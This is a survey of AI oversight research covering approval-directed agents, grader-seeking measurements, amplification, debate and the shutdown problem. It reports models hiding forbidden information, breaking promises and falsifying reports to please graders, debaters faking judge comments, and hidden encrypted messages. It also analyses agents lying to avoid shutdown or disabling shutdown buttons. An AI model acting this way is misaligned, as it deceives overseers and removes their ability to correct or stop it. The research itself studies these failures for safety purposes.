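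The exact approval came from a policy that already played the game as intended, so the overseer had perfect foresight. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. The agent then often had to plan several steps ahead to do well, but if it planned too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did well without blocking the camera at some intermediate planning distance.

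Heath calculated learned approval as the predicted probability that an action belonged to intended play minus the probability that it belonged to the trick. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million. Its agent usually failed the task altogether, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath attributes the failures to too little training.

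### When approval depends on outcomes

The method works only if the overseer judges an action without seeing what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a third experiment, in which a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide forbidden information in the summaries, but MONA did not. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the quality of that decision as the summary's approval score. The problem returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy.

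The safest kind of approval, in their view, comes from overseers who consider how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. This is very restrictive because the overseers must be able to complete the plan. A less restrictive option is for them to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. They could also use a prediction market, but traders who foresee that a trick will work would bid up its price, and the overseers might then reward it without understanding why. The least restrictive option is to wait for the final result and reward every action accordingly, which is ordinary RL.

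MONA has drawbacks. Almost by definition, it earns less measured reward than ordinary RL. The agent also cannot easily learn good strategies that its overseer does not understand. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score.

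MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the expected answers. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for later systems whose strategies people might not be able to follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

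### Learning to please the grader

Much of today's RL uses an automated *grader* to score a model's work, for instance by running tests on its code. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and textbooks, describing a grader and a developer with opposite preferences. For example, the grader might like Python programmers to use list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents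 with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

gap = (share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share using comprehensions when the leadership prefers them)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The two parties must have opposite preferences, because if the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users shared it and follow it for their sake. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one such test, a model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that.

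*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader over the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. Preferences among those three changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some kinds of task and smaller or uncertain on others.

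Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

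To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The measurements mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

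This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to care about its grader, at least in programming tasks and before safety training. The late version of o3 often took the action it expected the grader to reward, so it resembled an approval-directed agent with a bad overseer. Christiano's agent would instead follow a person's considered judgment. The measurements do not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later.

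More training may not remove the tendency. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders reward honesty in that situation. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model can do well on safety tests and still behave badly when it believes no grader is present.

### An imagined overseer

Steven Byrnes reconsidered Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He does not think Christiano's later methods for building such agents would work well, but he thinks the basic idea may still be viable without them.

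Byrnes starts from a comparison by another researcher, Abram Demski. An agent that wants its utility function to produce a high number might edit the function. It will not do so if it judges every plan by its current function, which gives a low score to the plan of editing it. Similarly, an agent that wants a person to approve of the results might brainwash them, but it will not if it judges the plan by what the person thinks now.

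Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick, finds the idea appalling and drops it. Alex's decision depends on Hugh's imagined opinion of the plan rather than his actual reaction later. Byrnes takes this as evidence that general intelligence is compatible with approval-direction, though other motives can still outweigh Alex's pride.

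One remaining problem is that a real person cannot inspect the billions or trillions of plans an AI system might consider, so the system needs a learned substitute, which may differ from the person in important ways. Another, raised by a commenter, is what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval had drifted from what is good.

The substitute for the overseer may also know too little. If a system working on nanotechnology considers an experiment that relies on concepts its overseer has never heard of, an accurate imitation of the overseer will not be able to evaluate it. Byrnes has no solution to either problem, and does not claim to have a plan for building safe AI.

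## Helping overseers keep up: amplification, debate and informed oversight

RLHF and approval-directed agents both need an overseer who can tell good work from bad. Being more intelligent than the machine is not always enough, as an example from Taylor and colleagues shows. A fairly simple system that is supposed to write original novels could reword an existing novel by a rule, so that a text search finds no match. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but they would first have to know which book to look for, so the plagiarism is harder to detect than to commit.

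Sometimes extra intelligence does not help an overseer. An image generator could encrypt a message with someone's public key and hide it in the least significant bits of a cat picture, which are normally random. An overseer without the matching private key has no effective way to tell the encrypted bits from random ones.

Taylor and colleagues call the general problem *informed oversight*, and discuss Christiano's suggestion that the system should output a report along with each action. If the system writes a novel, the report could list the books the novel copies from or refers to. Training would have to reward the system for informative reports even when they lower the rating of the action, as an admission of plagiarism would.

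Nobody knows what the report should contain in general. A list of books can help an overseer detect plagiarism but not hidden messages, and if designers add an item for each offence, the report covers only the offences they have thought of. A free-form report could mention anything, but the overseer would then have to judge whether it is complete and true, which is much the same problem the report was meant to solve.

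*Automated alignment* research, in which AI agents do the safety research themselves, makes oversight harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that such agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones and may produce arguments that people cannot evaluate. Models that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's. This concern applies to all the methods below, because they use AI to help the overseer.

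### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up the overseer's ability in small steps. A person H receives a question and may put smaller questions to several copies of a model X. H reads the copies' answers and combines them into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team of one person and several copies. They then train X to give the team's answer by itself, without splitting the question, and the improved X joins H for the next round. In effect,

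Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ)

At first the model X answers at random, so the person H can answer only questions H could have answered alone. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and produces most of the training data.

One of their test problems amounts to passing a parcel around a group in which each person always hands it to the same neighbour. H can look up a single pass. Suppose Anna passes to Ben, Ben to Carl, Carl to Dora and Dora to Eve.

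In the first round, the question is who has the parcel two passes after Anna. H looks up who Anna passes to (Ben) and then who Ben passes to (Carl), and answers "Carl". After training on many such questions, X can answer any two-pass question directly.

In the second round, the question is who has it four passes after Anna. H asks one copy of X who has it two passes after Anna and hears "Carl". H asks another copy who has it two passes after Carl, hears "Eve", and gives that as the answer. X then learns to answer four-pass questions directly.

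H did no more work in the second round than in the first. If σᵏ(x) is the person who has the parcel k passes after x, H is using the rule

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

and each round doubles the number of passes, so the fifth round reaches 32.

Christiano and colleagues hope that the same process would work for questions such as which of two designs for a public transport system is better. H could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs and look for risks. In earlier rounds, H would have split the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. H's values would shape how H weighs the answers, so nobody would have to write them down as a reward function. An approval-directed agent could then use the team's ratings in place of one person's.

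### What amplification needs

The person and the copies must do better together than one copy does alone. Even a 10 per cent improvement gives X something to learn from, so they do not have to be efficient. Organisations often outperform individuals, which is encouraging, but the 2018 experiments did not test whether people can split the questions that matter, because they used a hand-written program to split questions in five artificial tasks with known answers. Models trained with amplification learned these tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers in the ordinary way, using about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

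Errors must also not build up. Suppose each round of training adds an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake. X then gets 99 per cent of two-pass questions right. A four-pass answer needs two correct two-pass answers and no new mistake, so X gets 0.99³, or 97 per cent, of those right. For 32 passes the figure is 0.99³¹, or 73 per cent. In the experiments, the loss from one level to the next was slight. The program that split the questions could also answer "?" when the smaller answers contradicted each other, and a person could do the same.

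The third requirement is that training preserves the team's good behaviour. X learns only to match the team's answers, and may reach them in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much faster than solving it in pieces. But a model could also match the answers in training and behave differently elsewhere, which is the problem of inner alignment. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the current model also oversee the model itself whenever the training target changes. They could do this partly by inspecting its internals.

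*Recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to tasks where people judge work rather than answer questions. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can evaluate unaided, using a reward model for each task. The assistants then help people evaluate a harder task, and those evaluations train the next reward model. To help people evaluate a novel, for example, one assistant might summarise the plot and another might search for similar books. Guan and Hou point out in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that mistakes in the early reward models may carry over into the later ones.

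### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge less capable than either picks the winner. Debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

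The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. A single adviser can convince a judge of any answer that has a short proof, such as a completed Sudoku. Problems of this kind form the class NP. But a proof that White can force a win within 50 moves in a chess-like game would have to give White's reply to everything Black might do, and would be far too long to read. In a debate over this claim, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to see who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

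Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. The number of bits the judge has to inspect grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so for a million-bit question it is a small multiple of 20.

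These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that no AI, however superhuman, is likely to solve the hardest cases of even NP problems. It argues that a theory of oversight should instead start from what machines can learn.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more damaging problem, which came up in debates between people in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct what they called an *obfuscated argument*, which contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

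Suppose a debater breaks a false claim into 100 steps, only one of which is false. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step to attack, and a guess has a one in 100 chance of being right. The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because an honest argument with 100 difficult steps looks the same. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they wrote that the problem may also limit amplification.

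One response is to require debaters to write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls this *doubly efficient* debate, because the debaters need only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs to consult human judgment only a limited number of times. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, however, the written-out argument can be far longer than the machine's own reasoning. If its length grew with the square of the number of reasoning steps, a million steps of reasoning would take a trillion steps to write out.

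Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a different response, *prover-estimator debate*. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into steps, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice then picks a step and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

In the example with 100 steps, Bob can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice cannot gain by disputing any of these figures, because she does not know where the flaw is either. But her argument needs all 100 steps to be true, and if they are independent, the chance of that is only 37 per cent, so Bob wins without having to find the flaw.

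An honest Alice would have the same trouble with a long chain of true steps, because small doubts about each step would be enough to defeat it. She can be sure of winning only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. For a program, this might mean many overlapping tests instead of one long proof. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects true claims, but a dishonest Alice still loses on average. Three later co-authors found an error in the original proof's definition of stability and corrected it in the 2026 version.

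Guan and Hou tried the method on questions about long texts, using small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover hardly changed, and its steps often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, but they do not regard the result as a refutation. Their models were too weak for the experiment to test obfuscation.

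### People as judges

The first experiments with debate had mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that short debates in 2022 did not significantly help people answer questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found benefits when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In that setting a debater can help just by quoting the right passage, so it is a poor test of whether debate helps judges follow difficult reasoning.

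In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges, who were 507 people across all the experiments and several AI models, chose a statement before the debate and again after it. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who defended either the true statement or the false one.

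| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but a single judge still ended up only somewhat more accurate than guessing, which would have scored 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges also did better on related questions they had not seen debated, but that improvement could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite statistically significant.

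Human judges can also be swayed by how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

### Weaker models as judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and argued for it, with or without a critic, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no clear difference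 in the other two.

One critique gave most of the benefit of debate, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critique. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. After adding mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, described the condition for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

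It may also help to have the models cooperate instead of compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which two strong models look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either can change its position. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with ordinary debate. However, the method assumes that the models are broadly honest, while debate was meant for cases where one of them may not be.

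The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which measured how often a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

### Training with debate

All these experiments used debate to judge finished models. If developers use the verdicts as rewards, the models also learn what persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an encouraging early test, in which judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win.

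In a larger test at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

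| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. More importantly, the critic kept Alice's accuracy near its peak later in training. Without a critic, she learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. This matters because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

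The benefit depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, a word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. It is unclear whether the benefit would extend to tasks without a definite right answer, where people most need the help.

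## The shutdown problem: why a goal-seeking agent resists being switched off

People may discover a flaw in an AI system only once it is running, however carefully they supervise it, and they will then want to stop and correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues asked how to build a capable agent that would let them do so. By their definition, a *corrigible* agent has at least four traits. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds other systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

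Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive anyone, so they think penalising it for deceiving people or blocking the button is the wrong way to get these traits. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. If deception still serves the agent's goal, a penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the designers' definition of deception.

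### A button and three actions

Soares and colleagues studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and therefore the easiest to analyse. Their agent has a normal utility function U_N, which is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which favours shutting down safely. The problem is to combine them into one function U that meets five requirements:

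1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and takes a final action. The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to apply U_N if the programmers don't press the button and U_S if they do. The agent's incentives then depend on c, the utility of shutting down when told to.

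Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and leaves a 50 per cent chance that someone will. The agent could instead reassure the programmers with a lie, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either manipulation costs 1 point, so it is worth only 9 if nobody presses the button. The expected utilities are

default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

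lie: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

alarm: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent lies to avoid shutdown if c is below 7.75 and alarms the programmers to cause shutdown if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general version for actions that lose the agent some utility. The agent prefers such an action to the default if the action makes a button press less likely and c is low enough (Theorem 1), or if it makes a press more likely and c is high enough (Theorem 2). An agent that seeks shutdown but cannot reach the button might do damage on purpose so that people press it.

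The agent leaves the button alone when shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 to it, but this range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025 if the agent loses only 0.1 by manipulating, instead of 1. The right shutdown value also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 20 from carrying on, a shutdown value of 10 is much too low, and it starts to lie.

### Utility indifference

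Stuart Armstrong, one of the four researchers, had proposed a repair called *utility indifference*. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes it as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. The idea is to compensate the agent for shutdown, by an amount that adjusts to its circumstances. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that took the first action a₁ receives U_S plus the following if someone presses the button:

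f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, the default action scores 10 and both manipulations score 9, whatever c is, so the agent chooses the default. It also shuts down when told to, because f depends only on its first action and so cannot affect which final action is best.

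Unfortunately, the compensation also covers any damage the agent does to the shutdown process. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, and suppose that software ignoring shutdown commands is slightly easier to write.

| | Software that obeys | Software that ignores commands |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
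| U_S if someone does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if someone does | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent writes the software that ignores commands, and would do so even if the saving were tiny and the harm enormous. Before anyone presses the shutdown button, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will ever press it. It will therefore not give up anything to keep the button working or to make its successors obey it. According to Arbital, if the agent can rewrite its own code, it will not retain its shutdown function.

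This false certainty can also lead the agent to press the button itself. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value of U_N is 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The agent acts as if the arm prevented tails, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent without access to its button could get the same result by committing to do something destructive whenever U_N turns out to be low, so that people shut it down.

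In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *causal indifference*, which fixes both faults in these examples. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

where "do" means that the agent imagines something outside its control setting the button. The obedient software now scores 10 + 0 and the other software 10.01 − 1,000. The arm is useless, because the imagined coin remains fair whatever happens to the button. According to *Human Control*, such an agent prepares to obey and avoids building subagents that would not, but it still has no incentive to inform people properly. Arbital mentions a suspicion that it might also misjudge the real world, because it ignores real correlations between the button and other events.

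*Human Control* offers a stricter standard, *shutdown instructability*. The agent must shut down when asked. It must also ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than continuing. And it must be cautious, meaning that turning it off is not expected to do people net harm. Without this last condition, an agent could obey every order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by taking over an electricity network. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does people no harm on average. However, vigilance and caution both depend on what people really value, and if designers could specify those values, they would have much less need for a shutdown button.

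Even U_S is hard to write. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, an immediate halt might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Agents that learn to avoid interruptions

A reinforcement learner can learn to avoid shutdown without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so going out earns only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it ends up behaving as if nobody would interrupt it again.

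Some common algorithms already ignore interruptions, provided that the interruption only temporarily overrides the agent's actions. Q-learning values each action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if someone then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next, so it learns that some places lead to interruptions. Sarsa also ignores interruptions if its calculation instead uses the action its own policy would have chosen. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) was wrong to attribute the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following. Algorithms that just look for the policy with the most reward have an incentive to avoid interruptions in any way that works.

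Orseau and Armstrong also extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But as Arbital points out, they assumed agents that do not modify themselves, so the result does not address whether an agent would keep its shutdown function. Current safety guidance uses "interruptibility" differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent using mechanisms it cannot tamper with. This safeguard is external to the agent and does not depend on its incentives.

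### Thornley's theorem

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximise expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) covers a wider class. Its agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens after it. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent's preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each.

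| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available. |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to evaluate its actions now. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two futures differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it has no preference between them. |
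| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not mind moving probability from one to the other. |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y. |

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The proof relies mainly on Better Chances, since an agent that prefers the button unpressed can make the future it prefers more likely by preventing a press.

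This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures, but Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in both a short life and a long one. If it has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. If each life can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. The theorem also requires *Completeness*, the assumption that if an agent does not prefer either of two lotteries, it is exactly indifferent between them. Some recent designs for shutdownable agents give up this assumption.

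Manipulating the shutdown button takes time and resources, which might deter the agent. But Thornley's Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes use them anyway. An agent willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 later may also give up 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so designers cannot simply remove it.

### Goals that fit the training

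Neither set of theorems establishes which preferences a trained agent will have. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) starts from the fact that many goals fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the end, so pursuing either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end, earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

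Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible* set as all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random. It then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can reach only states that never came up in training.

Suppose one of those states is a room where the agent can stay, and the discount factor is 0.9, so that staying forever counts as ten visits. One compatible goal gives 8 points for shutting down and 0.5 for each visit to the room. The agent shuts down, because shutdown earns 8 points and staying in the room earns only 5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown earns 0.5 and staying earns 80, so the agent stays in the room. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in it. If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown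 has n counterparts that do not, so at least n/(n + 1) of these goals, or 90 per cent with nine rooms, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The swap works because shutdown happens once, while a room can provide reward repeatedly. It also requires that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions and the random choice of goal as simplifications, and ask for research on how realistic they are.

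### What a request changes

Thorstad argues that none of this shows that people would struggle to stop an AI system from causing an existential catastrophe. Thorstad requires only that an agent about to do great harm shut down when asked, not try to prevent the request, and be otherwise competent. Thorstad does not mind if the agent also encourages people to shut it down in such cases.

According to the general argument from instrumental incentives, staying on serves almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. Staying on may therefore serve one of the agent's goals while defeating the rest.

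Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request can change what an agent does. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent may also respond to requests, for example because it cares about respecting them. Such an agent prefers a future in which it obeys a request to stop over one in which it is asked to stop and tampers with the button. This preference violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

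A shutdown request can also be evidence of danger, as in an assistance game. Suppose that carrying on without a catastrophe is worth 10, a catastrophe −1,000 and shutdown 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, the expected value of carrying on is about 9. If a request raises that chance to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to −40.5, and by Thornley's own theorem the agent will try to bring about its shutdown.

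Defenders can answer that this calculation assumes the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. If its goal gives 10 points for carrying on whatever happens to people, the request does not affect its choice. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would resist, but asks for an argument that trained agents will be this indifferent to people. The dog is disobedient too, Thorstad writes, "but he will not eat me", and an agent may likewise often fail to do what we want without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

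This seems a fair demand if the theorems are meant to show that catastrophe is likely. It is a weaker objection to studying shutdown, since people want a reliable shutdown button because they may be wrong about their agent's goals.

Defenders can also point out that in the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts before the programmers decide whether to press the button. An agent that expects a shutdown request can therefore prevent it by hiding whatever would prompt it. Thorstad's own version of the problem forbids such hiding, but an argument about how agents respond to requests does not show that they will refrain from it. Thorstad could correctly reply that expecting a request is also evidence of danger, but again this helps only if the agent cares about the danger.

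### How training generalises

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar that an agent learns a great deal from training about situations it has never met. If you found someone's pet albino snake unattended, you could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. You would almost certainly walk away, because you have learned that stealing is wrong. But if every goal that fitted your past behaviour were equally likely, the chance that you would walk away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each new option. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour them in new situations.

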